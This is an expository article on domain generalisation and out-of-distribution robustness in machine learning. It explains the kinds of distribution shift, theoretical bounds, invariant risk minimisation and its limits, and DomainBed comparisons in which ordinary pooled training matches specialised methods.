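# Domain generalisation and out-of-distribution robustness: does training on many domains give machines human-like transfer?

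## Domains, distribution shift and what it means to generalise

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a machine learning model on data from several sources so that it also works on data from a new source. The sources may be hospitals, cities, cameras or drawing styles. Most machine learning relies on the assumption that the data a model is used on comes from the same distribution as its training data, and the usual guarantees about accuracy depend on this. In practice, the assumption is often false. A model with excellent test scores can begin to make mistakes when a hospital buys a new scanner or a carmaker starts selling in a country with snow.

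In their survey *Domain Generalization* (2021), Zhou, Liu and colleagues trace the problem to a 2011 paper by Blanchard and colleagues on sorting the cells in patients' blood samples. Experts sorted the cells by hand, which was slow. A classifier trained on past patients did not generalise to new ones because the data differ from patient to patient, and collecting training data for each new patient was not feasible. Muandet and colleagues later named the problem in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (2013). In computer vision, Torralba and Efros demonstrated the problem by training models on one image collection and testing them on another. One of their classifiers, which detected people, scored 99.6% on the collection it was trained on and 11.8% on a different one.

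Formally, a domain is a joint distribution P(x, y) over inputs x and answers, or labels, y. For animal photographs, x is the pixels and y is the name of the animal. Distribution shift means that P(x, y) differs between training and use, and an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a distribution other than the training one. These definitions cover changes as small as a slightly dimmer lamp and as large as a different planet.

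### Kinds of shift

The joint distribution factors as P(x)P(y|x) or P(y)P(x|y), and each standard kind of shift is a change in one of these factors. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while P(y|x), the rule that links input to answer, stays the same. A classifier trained on photographs of dogs and horses faces covariate shift when it is given pencil sketches, since a sketch of a dog still counts as a dog.

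Under *label shift*, the frequencies of the classes change but the appearance of each class does not. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives a medical example. A clinic trains a pneumonia detector in August on chest X-rays from patients of whom 0.1% have the disease. In January, the same detector flags 5% of patients. The model is unchanged, so the patients must have changed: pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray but has become more common. The true rate may well exceed 5%, because a model that learned that pneumonia is rare will tend to classify doubtful cases as healthy. Assuming covariate shift here would be a mistake, because that assumption holds the probability of pneumonia given a cough fixed, and in an epidemic that probability rises.

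*Concept shift* is a change in the relation between input and answer, so that the same input calls for a different answer. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) rated it the hardest kind of shift that researchers had tackled. They considered the problem impossible to solve at the time when the inputs change as well. How often concept shift occurs depends on the type of data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) contrasts images, which people label consistently and where most shifts are in the inputs, with tables of records, where the relation often changes because the table omits something important. For instance, two people of the same age, schooling and occupation may earn different amounts in two regions, and a model cannot account for the difference if the table omits local wage levels.

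Researchers use these terms less consistently than the definitions suggest. Moreno-Torres and colleagues, who call label shift "prior probability shift", complained in 2012 that inconsistent terms did the field a disservice, and the problem persists. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, uses "semantic shift" for a test set whose labels never occurred in training, while *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) uses it for a changed relation between input and target. Zhou and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in the set of possible labels, where most writers mean a change in label frequencies.

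It is usually hard to tell from real data which kind of shift has occurred. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) trained an animal classifier on photographs from ten motion-triggered cameras in the American Southwest and tested it at those locations and at nine others in the same region. It mislabelled 19.06% of the animal photographs at familiar locations and 41.04% at new ones. The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so label shift probably explains little of the gap. Cropping the photographs to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%. The error rate at new locations was still more than double the rate at familiar ones, which suggests that the wider scenery explains only part of the gap.

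### What each method may use from the target domain

The ordinary way to train a model is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). A loss function ℓ measures how wrong the prediction f(x) is when the true answer is y, and training looks for the f with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The aim is a low average loss over the whole distribution, which is estimated by the average loss on the training sample. With data from several domains, empirical risk minimisation (ERM) pools all the examples and ignores which domain each came from.

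The goal of domain generalisation is to train a model on several domains and achieve low error on another domain that contributed nothing to training. PACS, a popular benchmark, consists of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train a model on three styles and test it on the fourth, usually repeating the process with each style held out in turn.

Several neighbouring fields also transfer knowledge between domains or tasks. They are easiest to tell apart by the data they use from the target domain, where the model has to perform. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) classifies them this way. The table applies this scheme to a model that reads medical scans.

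| Setting | Data from the target domain during training | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Multitask learning | Labelled data, since the targets are the training tasks themselves | Several hospitals supply scans with diagnoses, and the model serves those same hospitals |
| Transfer learning | Labelled data | A new hospital supplies some scans with diagnoses |
| Domain adaptation | Usually unlabelled data | A new hospital supplies scans without diagnoses |
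| Domain generalisation | None | The model arrives at a new hospital that has supplied nothing |

The definitions are a little loose. Some work on domain adaptation allows a few labelled examples from the target, and some work on domain generalisation trains on a single source domain. The two also differ in aim. *CLIP-Powered Domain Generalization and Domain Adaptation* (2025) explains that adaptation serves one particular target, whereas generalisation has to prepare for domains that nobody has specified. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021), in *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, consider domain generalisation harder and more realistic than adaptation. Which is more realistic depends on the application. If the new hospital can send a thousand scans before the model goes live, adapting to them is simpler. For a car that meets a new kind of weather on the road, no such data exist beforehand.

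### Cows and grass

Beery and colleagues illustrated the problem with a commercial image-recognition service. It identified a cow on an Alpine pasture with 99% confidence, but for a cow on a beach its top five labels included "No Person", "Water" and "Seashore" and no animal. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turns this into a thought experiment in which most pictures of cows show green fields, so a network can reach a low training error by classifying green landscapes as cows. A version with invented numbers shows how a second domain can help.

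Suppose a detector uses two yes-or-no cues, grass and a cow-like body shape, to decide whether a photograph contains a cow. Half of all photographs contain a cow, and the two cues err independently. On farm A, grass agrees with the correct answer in 95% of photographs. Shape agrees in 90%, because animals sometimes lie down or stand behind a fence. Out of 1,000 photographs, a detector that follows grass gets 50 wrong and one that follows shape gets 100 wrong, so training on farm A alone favours grass.

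On farm B, the cows spend much of the day in a concrete yard and many of the meadows are empty. Grass matches the correct answer in only 60% of photographs there, while shape still matches it in 90%. If we pool 1,000 photographs from each farm, grass is right in 950 + 600 = 1,550 of the 2,000, or 77.5%, and shape is right in 1,800, or 90%. A classifier that relies on grass makes 450 errors, and one that relies on shape makes 200, so ordinary ERM now learns to rely on shape. This requires no special algorithm and no record of which farm each photograph came from.

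The benefit appears on a third farm, C, that supplied no training data. Suppose farm C is dry, with cows on bare earth and a green strip along the road, so that judging by grass alone gives the right answer in 30% of photographs. The detector trained on farm A is right 30% of the time there. The one trained on both farms is right 90% of the time, provided that cows on farm C are as easy to recognise by shape as cows elsewhere.

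Grass is a *spurious feature*, a cue that predicts the answer in some domains but not others, and shape is an *invariant feature*, whose relation to the answer is the same in every domain. The kind of shift depends partly on which input is used. The move from A to B is a covariate shift if the input is the whole photograph, because a person would apply the word "cow" in the same way on every farm. If the input is only the grass, the probability of a cow falls from 95% to 60%, so the same move amounts to concept shift.

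Adding a domain does not always have this effect. If grass had agreed with the answer in 88% of photographs on farm B, the pooled figure would be 91.5% and ERM would still rely on grass. The pooled figure would also be 91.5% if farm B kept its original 60% but supplied only one photograph for every nine from farm A. Farm B helped because it contained many photographs in which grass disagreed with the answer. Training on farm B alone would also have led ERM to rely on shape. The benefit depends on how often the added data contradict the spurious cue, and the number of domains is at best a rough guide to that.

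Arjovsky and colleagues built an experiment in which the same arithmetic leads ERM to rely on the wrong feature. They coloured handwritten digits red or green and trained a network to classify them as low or high. They flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a digit's shape agreed with its label 75% of the time. Colour agreed with the label in 80% of cases in one training domain and 90% in the other, an average of 85%. ERM on the pooled data relied mainly on colour. Its accuracy was 87.4% in training but 17.1% in a test domain where colour agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The same kind of network, trained on grey images, reached 73.0% in that test domain. The difference between 80% and 90% was evidence that colour was unreliable, but pooling the training domains discarded it.

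Even in the favourable case, the conclusion about farm C assumes that shape will still be a reliable cue there, which no photograph from farms A and B can confirm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, makes the general point that OOD generalisation is possible only if the training domains are related in some way to the domain of use.

### Three senses of generalising

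The task never changes in the cow example. The detector answers the same question about pictures that look different. People often mean more than this when they talk of generalising across contexts, and it helps to keep three cases apart:

- **The same task with new-looking inputs.** A detector that learned cows on pasture has to find them on a beach.
- **A new task of a known kind.** Someone who can identify cattle breeds has to learn to identify breeds of sheep, from a handful of examples.
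- **An unfamiliar task whose rules the learner has to discover.** A player sits down to a game without instructions and has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

Most research on domain generalisation tests models on the same task with inputs that look different. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's description of the field, every training dataset contains examples of one task collected under different conditions. There are exceptions, such as systems that match images of the same person across cameras, where the people in the test are new. Research on new tasks of a known kind mostly falls under *meta-learning*, or learning to learn. *A Generalization Error Bound for Multi-class Domain Generalization* (2019) notes that meta-learning assumes some labelled data for the new task.

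Tasks with unknown rules come up mainly in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the agent's observations, the effects of its actions and the reward itself among the things that can change. Researchers call all of these changes OOD, so the label alone doesn't show which of them an agent faces. A familiar maze in new colours is a much easier problem for an agent than a maze where the goal has moved.

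Claims about human transfer often concern new tasks and unknown rules. Zhou and colleagues call OOD generalisation "a capability natural to humans" in a survey largely about photographs, sketches and street scenes. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, claims that models generalise far worse than people, and he means much more than recognising pictures. A model might match people at naming objects in unfamiliar drawings and still be much slower to learn a new game, so a result for one kind of generalisation cannot be assumed to hold for another.

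The main question is how close training on many domains brings a model to applying what it has learned in new contexts as easily as people do, and for which of these kinds of generalising. Two related questions are how widely developers train models this way and, where people transfer knowledge better than specialised systems, why they do.

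## What theory says can carry over to an unseen domain

No training method can guarantee good results on an unseen domain from the training data alone. Suppose a detector has learned to recognise cows on farms A and B, and a new farm keeps shaggy animals absent from the training photographs, which could be Highland cattle or yaks. The training photographs are the same either way, so a given method produces the same detector. If that detector labels 80% of the animals "cow", it is right 80% of the time if they are cattle and 20% of the time if they are yaks. Averaged over the two possibilities, every method scores 50%, whatever share of the animals its detector labels "cow".

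A guarantee therefore needs an assumption that ties the new domain to the old ones. Theorists have assumed that the new domain is close to the training domains, that all domains come from a common distribution over domains, or that some relation between input and answer holds in every domain.

### When the domains are close

The best-known result of the first kind comes from Shai Ben-David and colleagues, who published it in 2010 for domain adaptation. Write ε_S(h) for the error rate of a classifier h on the training domain S (the source), and ε_T(h) for its error rate on the target domain T. For every h in a family of classifiers H,

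ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + D(S, T) + β

The source error, ε_S(h), can be measured on labelled training data. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs, and the divergence, D(S, T), is the largest difference between these two shares over all pairs. (Many papers, including *Self-training through Classifier Disagreement for Cross-Domain Opinion Target Extraction* (2023), write this term as half of a divergence d, which is then twice the difference described here.) The last term, β, is the error of the best joint predictor, which is the lowest ε_S + ε_T that any single classifier in H achieves.

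To prove the bound, let h* be the best joint predictor. On the target, h can be wrong only where it disagrees with h* or where h* is wrong, so ε_T(h) is at most their rate of disagreement plus ε_T(h*). The rate of disagreement on the target exceeds the rate on the source by at most D. On the source, h and h* disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree at a rate of at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these steps gives ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + D + ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*).

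The cow example shows that the bound may be of little help in choosing a classifier. Suppose H contains two detectors, one that follows grass and one that follows shape, with farm A as the source and dry farm C as the target. Grass is wrong in 5% of photographs on farm A and 70% on farm C, while shape is wrong in 10% on both. If the cues err independently, the detectors disagree on 14% of photographs from A and 66% of those from C, so D is 52 percentage points. Shape is the best joint predictor, so β = 10 + 10 = 20 points. The bound for the grass detector is 5 + 52 + 20 = 77%, close to its true error of 70%. For the shape detector it is 82%, but the true error is only 10%. Both bounds are correct, but they rank the detectors in the wrong order because D and β are the same for every classifier in the family and only the source error differs.

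The divergence D counts only the differences between the two distributions that some pair of classifiers in H would reveal, and researchers can estimate it from unlabelled inputs. The L¹ distance counts every difference, but it cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples and can make the bound needlessly loose, according to *Pseudo-Trilateral Adversarial Training for Domain Adaptive Traversability Prediction* (2023). If β is large, no classifier in H does well on both domains, and training on the source cannot be expected to produce a good one for the target. Estimating β usually takes some labelled target data, according to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020). In domain generalisation, no target data is available during training, so researchers cannot measure either D or β in advance.

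The bound did suggest a way to train. If a network turns its inputs into features that have the same distribution in every training domain, D between those domains becomes small. But the features that match best may be the wrong ones. Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, give a counterexample in which the features match even within each class. Each input consists of two numbers, x₁ = c + a and x₂ = a, where a is a constant that differs between domains. The answer is "yes" when the hidden number c is at least zero. The constant is 1 in the first training domain and 2 in the second, but c is lower on average by 1 in the second, so the two differences cancel in x₁. In both domains x₁ lies between 2 and 4 for "yes" and between −1 and 1 for "no", so a cut at 1.5 classifies every training example correctly. In a test domain where a is 0, "yes" examples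 have x₁ between 0 and 2, and three quarters of them fall below the cut, so accuracy drops to 62.5%. The rule x₁ − x₂ recovers c and is right in every domain, but its distribution differs between the training domains, so a method that requires matching distributions would reject it.

The same paper reports an experiment with networks trained on data with two features. One feature had a simple but unreliable relation to the label, and the other had a more complicated but stable one. In the test domain, ERM scored 57.6% and six methods that align feature distributions scored between 53.0% and 64.7%, so alignment helped a little at best. A method that was given the stable feature's value, and used it to match examples across domains, did much better, scoring 77.8%.

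### When the domains come from a common distribution

The work on blood cells that began the field relies on having many domains, rather than on closeness between one domain and another. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017), the longer version of their 2011 paper, treats patients as random draws from a distribution over domains, μ. Each patient is drawn from μ, and then cells are drawn from that patient. The new patient is another draw from the same μ, so past patients are evidence about the new one, just as past examples are evidence about the next example in ordinary learning.

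Suppose there are N training domains with n examples in each. Blanchard and colleagues bound the gap between the average training loss and the expected loss on a new domain. With probability at least 1 − δ, and with the constants that depend on the method gathered into c₁, c₂ and c₃, the gap is at most

c₁ ((log N + log(1/δ)) / n)^(α/2) + c₂ / √N + c₃ √(log(1/δ) / N)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that also depends on the method. More examples per domain shrink the first term towards zero. The other two do not contain n and shrink only as N grows, so halving them takes four times as many domains.

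Simple sampling arithmetic also indicates that learning is this slow, which an upper bound cannot prove. Suppose a fixed detector's error rate varies from farm to farm with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An average over four farms then estimates the error on a typical farm with a standard error of 10/√4 = 5 points, however many photographs each farm supplies. With 100 farms, the standard error is 1 point.

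The number of domains also limits which cues a learner can rule out. Suppose 1,000 irrelevant cues each happen to agree with the answer on half of all farms. With three training farms, an average of 125 cues will agree with the answer on every one. More photographs from the same farms will not rule out any of these cues. With ten training farms, only about one cue is expected to remain.

This kind of guarantee concerns only the average over μ, so it allows a very poor result on a rare domain. It also assumes that the training domains are random draws, but hospitals that agree to share data may differ systematically from those that do not, and the three training styles in PACS are not a random sample of visual styles.

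The method also uses more information than the strictest definition of domain generalisation allows, because its classifier takes an unlabelled sample from the new domain as an extra input. *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) places this approach, marginal transfer learning, between domain adaptation and domain generalisation. The sample helps most when the distribution of the inputs reveals which labelling rule applies. Pathologists do something similar when they use a plot of a patient's unlabelled cells to decide where to draw the boundary between types. Pooling is the special case in which the classifier does not use the sample.

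### When some relation is invariant

The third assumption allows new domains to be far from the old ones, provided that one relation stays the same. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate it with the task of predicting Y when X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. The best prediction from X₁ alone is the same in every domain, so the invariant rule uses X₁ and ignores X₂. ERM gives X₂ most of the weight because X₂ is a more accurate guide in the training data. But the usefulness of X₂ depends on how noisy Y is, and a change in how Y produces X₂ can make ERM's prediction arbitrarily bad.

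*Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) tries to find such rules without being told which features are causes. It splits a predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a final classifier w, which turns the features into an answer. With Rᵉ for the average loss in training domain e, the objective is

minimise Σₑ Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w, such that w minimises Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) in every training domain e

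Unlike pooling, IRM requires one final classifier to be the best choice in each domain separately. This requirement rules out features whose relation to the answer differs between domains.

Solving this directly is hard, because checking each constraint requires another round of optimisation. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replaced the constraint with a penalty:

minimise Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ ‖∇_w Rᵉ(w · Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

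Here Φ is the whole network and w is a dummy multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient measures how quickly the loss in one domain would change if the network's scores were scaled up or down slightly. If the gradient is zero in every domain, rescaling would not help in any of them. The weight λ sets how much invariance counts relative to accuracy.

The Colored MNIST experiment, which uses red and green digits, shows how the penalty works. We can compare a predictor that uses only colour with one that uses only shape, each with its confidence fitted to the pooled data. The loss is the usual logarithmic loss, summed over the two training domains.

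| Predictor | Agreement in training | Agreement in test | Training loss | Squared gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 80% and 90% | 10% | 0.845 | 0.015 |
| Shape only | 75% and 75% | 75% | 1.125 | 0 |

Training on the pooled data leads to a network that relies on colour, because colour gives a lower loss than shape. A network that uses both cues still follows colour whenever they conflict, because colour's 85% agreement with the label gives log-odds of 1.73, compared with 1.10 for shape's 75%. The penalty counts against colour because a confidence of 85% is too high for the first training domain and too low for the second, which gives colour a nonzero gradient in both. The shape predictor's loss is 0.28 higher, so it has the lower total loss once λ exceeds about 19 (0.28 divided by the colour predictor's penalty of 0.015).

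In the experiment, IRM reached 66.9% accuracy in the test domain, against 17.1% for ERM and a ceiling of 75% for any predictor that ignores colour. In training, IRM reached only 70.8%, against 87.4% for ERM, so anyone comparing the two on data from the training domains would have chosen ERM, despite its much lower test accuracy.

The experiment depends on the deliberate errors in its labels. Without them, shape would always match the label, and nothing would lead pooling to favour colour. In the dialogue that closes their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues agree that when some predictor is right in every domain, driving the training error to zero is a sensible way to look for it, although this may take data from many domains. They add that people label photographs by looking at them, so the relation between image and label is often stable. This may partly explain why pooling is so hard to beat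 on photographs.

### How many domains invariance needs

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that IRM works in a linear setting if the training domains are numerous and varied enough. They could not extend the proof to nonlinear models, which include all deep networks. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, examined both cases and found that IRM often fails.

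In their model, each input mixes invariant features with d other features whose relation to the label changes from domain to domain. If the mixing is linear, IRM finds the right predictor when there are more than d training domains. With d domains or fewer, some predictor that uses the changing features satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower training loss than the right one, so better optimisation would not lead IRM to the right predictor.

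For example, suppose that grass and sunlight are the only two changing features and are equally noisy. On farm 1, the strength of their association with cows is 3 for grass and 1 for sunlight, and on farm 2 it is 1 for grass and 3 for sunlight. Neither feature is invariant, but their sum has a strength of 4 on both farms, so IRM cannot distinguish it from a truly invariant feature. Adding a third farm rules out this sum unless the two strengths there also add up to 4. In general, each new domain rules out one such combination. Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data such as images to have far more changing features than there are training domains. If there are a thousand such features, IRM needs more than a thousand training domains, while PACS provides three.

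In the nonlinear case, even that way of counting fails. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only the invariant features near the training domains and all the features, as ERM would, everywhere else. Almost all the training data lie in the first region, so the predictor looks invariant and its penalty is tiny. In one version with 100 changing features, it departs from the ideal predictor on fewer than four training inputs in a million. In a test domain far enough from all the training domains, nearly every input lies in the second region, and the predictor behaves like ERM. If the changing features' relation to the label has also reversed strongly enough, it gets more than nine answers in ten wrong.

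This proves that a bad solution exists with nearly the same IRM objective value as a good one. It does not prove that training a network will find the bad solution, and training did not find it on Colored MNIST with two training domains. But the result removes the guarantee in the case IRM was designed for. The nonlinear predictor is safe only if the training domains roughly cover the possible domains, and Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that ERM should then do just as well.

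In Mahajan and colleagues' causal model of how images arise, different choices of causal features can produce the same data in every domain, so we cannot tell which choice is correct, however much of this data we have.

### Few domains and limited data

More recent work asks what is possible with the few domains that researchers usually have. Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, start from the fact that specialised methods have not consistently beaten ERM in fair comparisons. They assume that an image contains enough information to determine its label and that the training domains together cover every value of the causal features. A classifier that is optimal in every training domain will then also be optimal in unseen ones if it meets any one of three further conditions:

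- its representation keeps only the invariant information;
- the training domains cover every combination of causal and spurious features;
- it remains optimal under every transformation of the inputs that leaves the invariant information intact.

With few domains, nobody can check whether any of these sufficient conditions holds. Two other conditions are necessary. The classifier must be optimal in every training domain, and its representation must retain all the information about the invariant features. Vuong and colleagues argue that many methods violate the necessary conditions by pursuing the sufficient ones. For example, a method that forces features to match across domains may discard information it needs.

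The account is persuasive for alignment methods, but its assumptions are strong. It requires unlimited data from each domain and defines success as finding one classifier that is optimal in all of them. Colored MNIST has no such classifier, because the best predictor in each training domain uses colour, and the best one in the test domain uses colour in the opposite way.

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, drop the assumption of unlimited data. They study linear regression with a large source sample and a small labelled target sample, so their setting is adaptation rather than pure domain generalisation. They assume a researcher has some causal knowledge but not enough to identify the invariant features. In a skin cancer model, for example, the known causes of the disease might be the safe choice,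 but adding a symptom would improve predictions if its relation to the disease is the same in source and target patients. Each possible set of invariant features gives one candidate predictor trained on the source data, and the target sample is used to choose between them.

Whether a learner can reliably pick the best candidate depends on the margin, the difference in target error between that candidate and the others. With k candidates and n labelled target examples, the margin must be at least of the order of (log k)/n. If it is, and if the source sample is large and the inputs have not shifted too far, causal knowledge reduces the number of target examples needed to come within ε of the best possible error. With d features, that number is proportional to d instead of d/ε. For 50 features and ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, that is 50 examples instead of 5,000. Below that margin, no algorithm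 can reliably pick the better candidate, even with unlimited source data, but a wrong choice then adds little to the target error.

Large changes in the causal mechanisms tend to produce large margins, so causal knowledge is most useful when the target differs greatly from the source. Kostin and colleagues also acknowledge that invariant predictors often perform worse than ordinary ERM on realistic benchmarks, partly, they say, because a predictor restricted to invariant features may be stable but weak.

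### What a robust agent must have learned

The work above concerns how a learner could become robust. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, start instead with an agent that is already robust. They prove that if an agent performs well under a large enough set of shifts, it must have learned an approximate causal model of its surroundings.

A causal model describes which variables affect which others and how strongly, so it predicts the effect of intervening on one of them. The agent observes some of these variables and makes a decision, and a known utility function scores the result. Its *regret* is how far its utility falls below that of the best possible policy in the same domain. The shifts are interventions that change a variable's value without regard to the others, such as moving an object or fixing a value, and random mixtures of these. The agent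 knows which shift has occurred but cannot retrain. Knowing the shift makes the task easier, so an agent that had to work out the shift itself would need at least the same knowledge.

If the agent chooses optimally under all these shifts, its decisions determine the complete causal model of everything that influences the utility, including variables the agent never observes. If its regret is small but not zero, its decisions determine an approximate model, which may omit weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to the regret. Conversely, a good causal model is enough to find good policies after a shift.

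The proof recovers the model from the points at which the agent switches from one decision to another. In a toy case with invented numbers, admitting a patient is worth 3 points if the patient has a certain disease and −1 if not, and sending the patient home is worth 0. An observer knows these payoffs but not how common the disease is. The observer mixes two situations: with probability q the patient comes from the ordinary population, and otherwise from a group in which an intervention has cured everyone. If a share p of the ordinary population has the disease, admission is worth 4qp − 1 points on average, so an ideal doctor starts to admit patients once q passes 1/(4p). A switch at q = 1/2 means that p is 50%. The observer then repeats this after an intervention that makes everyone in the ordinary population smoke. If the switch now comes at q = 1/3, p has risen to 75%, and the observer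 has learned how much smoking raises the risk of the disease, with the doctor's decisions as the only evidence. Richens and Everitt show that queries of this kind can recover the whole model.

The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment variables that determine its utility. This is true of classification and prediction but not of most robotics or games, although Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to those too. The theorem also assumes that the best policy depends on the domain. It holds for "almost all" environments, which excludes finely balanced cases where a variable affects the outcome but never its average. The strongest condition is that the agent must be robust to interventions on every variable in the environment. An agent that is robust to only a few of these interventions may have learned less.

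Low regret is also a stricter standard than invariance. The invariant shape detector is right 90% of the time on every farm, but an agent that had also learned how grass relates to cows on farm A would be right 95% of the time there, so the detector has a regret of 5 percentage points on that farm. To avoid that regret, an agent has to learn how grass relates to cows on each farm, not merely that grass is unreliable.

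Here, "learned a causal model" also means only that the model can be reconstructed from the agent's policy. The theorem does not show whether the agent stores anything like a causal diagram or reasons with one. Richens and Everitt cite research that treats causal reasoning as central to human thought from childhood on, but their proof does not depend on how people or machines think.

The theorem also does not show that training on many domains produces such a model, only that robustness requires one. Richens and Everitt state that this creates an incentive to learn the model but does not guarantee that training will succeed. Sometimes the training data make success impossible. If a learner has only examples of X and Y from a single domain, the data may fit "X causes Y" and "Y causes X" equally well. The two call for different predictions after an intervention, so no training method can be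 robust to both possibilities without a further assumption.

Whether current methods can learn causal models in practice is an empirical question. Richens and Everitt cite a language model that other researchers had trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The model developed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered that representation, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even for positions that could not have occurred in training. This is promising, but Othello has a small board and a few fixed rules, and the model needed to learn only one game.

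## Benchmark comparisons of training methods

The theoretical guarantees depend on assumptions that nobody can check from the training domains, so researchers compare methods by experiment on held-out domains. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reviewed a hundred articles covering more than thirty algorithms. The algorithms' inventors had used different datasets, networks and rules for choosing settings in their tests. Under equal conditions, most of the advantage over ordinary training on pooled data disappeared.

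### How the methods work

ERM gives every training example the same weight. *Group distributionally robust optimisation* (Group DRO) instead concentrates on whichever training domain currently has the highest loss:

minimise maxₑ Rᵉ(f) over f

Group DRO keeps a weight for each domain and raises it when that domain's loss is high. In one version of the cow example, grass agrees with the answer in 95% of photographs on farm A and 88% on farm B, while shape agrees in 90% on both. ERM again relies on grass, but Group DRO relies on shape, because grass is wrong in 12% of photographs on farm B, its worst farm, while shape is wrong in only 10% on either farm. If grass were right 91% of the time on farm B, Group DRO would rely on grass too, and both methods would fail on the dry farm C.

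Another family of methods matches features across domains. *Domain-adversarial neural networks* (DANN) add a second network, the adversary a, which tries to guess the domain from the features φ(x). The main network learns to predict the label while making the adversary's guesses as poor as possible:

minimise over φ and w, maximise over a: L_label(w ∘ φ) − λ L_domain(a ∘ φ)

If even a good adversary can do no better than chance, the features have roughly the same distribution in every domain. CORAL, short for correlation alignment, pursues the same goal without an adversary. It computes the mean μ and the covariance C of the features in each domain and adds a penalty for the differences between each pair of domains:

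‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + ‖C₁ − C₂‖²

A close relative, MMD (maximum mean discrepancy), uses a more general measure of the difference between two distributions.

Matching features across domains can do harm when some classes are more common in one domain than in another. Suppose 80% of the photographs from farm A contain a cow, but only 20% of those from farm B do. A perfect cow detector's output would average 0.8 on farm A and 0.2 on farm B, so a matching penalty would count against it. A variant called C-DANN avoids this by matching features within each class. However, the counterexample from Mahajan and colleagues shows that the features that match best within classes may still be the wrong ones.

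*Meta-learning for domain generalisation* (MLDG) simulates a domain shift at every training step. It splits the training domains into two groups, for instance photographs and paintings in one and cartoons in the other. It then works out how a small training step on the first group would change the network's weights θ, and measures the loss on the second group with the changed weights. If F and G are the losses on the two groups, the objective is

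minimise F(θ) + β G(θ − α∇F(θ))

where α is the size of the trial step and β sets how much the second group counts. For small α, the second term is approximately β[G(θ) − α∇G(θ)·∇F(θ)]. The method therefore lowers the loss on both groups and also favours weights at which the two gradients point the same way, so that a step that helps with photographs and paintings also helps with cartoons.

*Data augmentation* alters the training images without changing their labels, by cropping or flipping them, shifting their colours or turning some grey. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe it as a way of removing features. A network that sees the same cow in colour and in grey learns not to depend on colour. This helps with a new domain if the altered property varies between domains. *Mixup* blends pairs of examples from different domains, along with their labels. An image made of 70% dog photograph and 30%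 horse sketch gets the label "0.7 dog, 0.3 horse".

The last family of methods, weight averaging, uses the mean of the network's weights over many training steps as the final weights. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2023), in *ERM++*, give several reasons why this might help. The average tends to lie in a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly. It also acts like an ensemble of networks, and including early steps keeps it close to the pretrained weights. SWAD, a well-known version, uses validation data to decide which stretch of training to average over. Unlike Group DRO, DANN or CORAL, weight averaging does not use information about which domain an example came from.

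### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built the testbed DomainBed to compare methods under the same conditions. Its first version included nine algorithms (ERM, IRM, Group DRO, DANN, C-DANN, CORAL, MMD, MLDG and Mixup) and seven image datasets. On the five datasets without handwritten digits, every algorithm started from the same ResNet-50, pretrained on labelled photographs from ImageNet, and used the same augmentation.

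The researchers hid each domain of each dataset in turn. For every algorithm and hidden domain, they drew 20 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate and the weight of the penalty, and trained a network with each. They selected one of the 20 by a fixed rule, and repeated the whole study three times with new random choices. Nine algorithms, 31 hidden domains, 20 combinations and three repeats make 16,740 networks. One of the rules they used required many more, so the total was 45,900.

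The table gives accuracy on the hidden domains, averaged within each dataset, with settings chosen on data held back from the training domains.

| Dataset | What differs between domains | ERM (%) | Best of the other eight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | How often colour agrees with the label | 52.0 | 52.0 (Group DRO) |
| Rotated MNIST | Angle of the digits | 98.0 | 98.1 (four methods) |
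| VLCS | Source collection of the photographs | 77.4 | 78.7 (DANN) |
| PACS | Visual style | 85.7 | 86.0 (CORAL) |
| Office-Home | Visual style | 67.5 | 69.0 (Mixup) |
| Terra Incognita | Location of the wildlife camera | 47.2 | 49.3 (MMD) |
| DomainNet | Visual style | 41.2 | 41.8 (CORAL and MLDG) |
| Average | | 67.0 | 67.2 (CORAL) |

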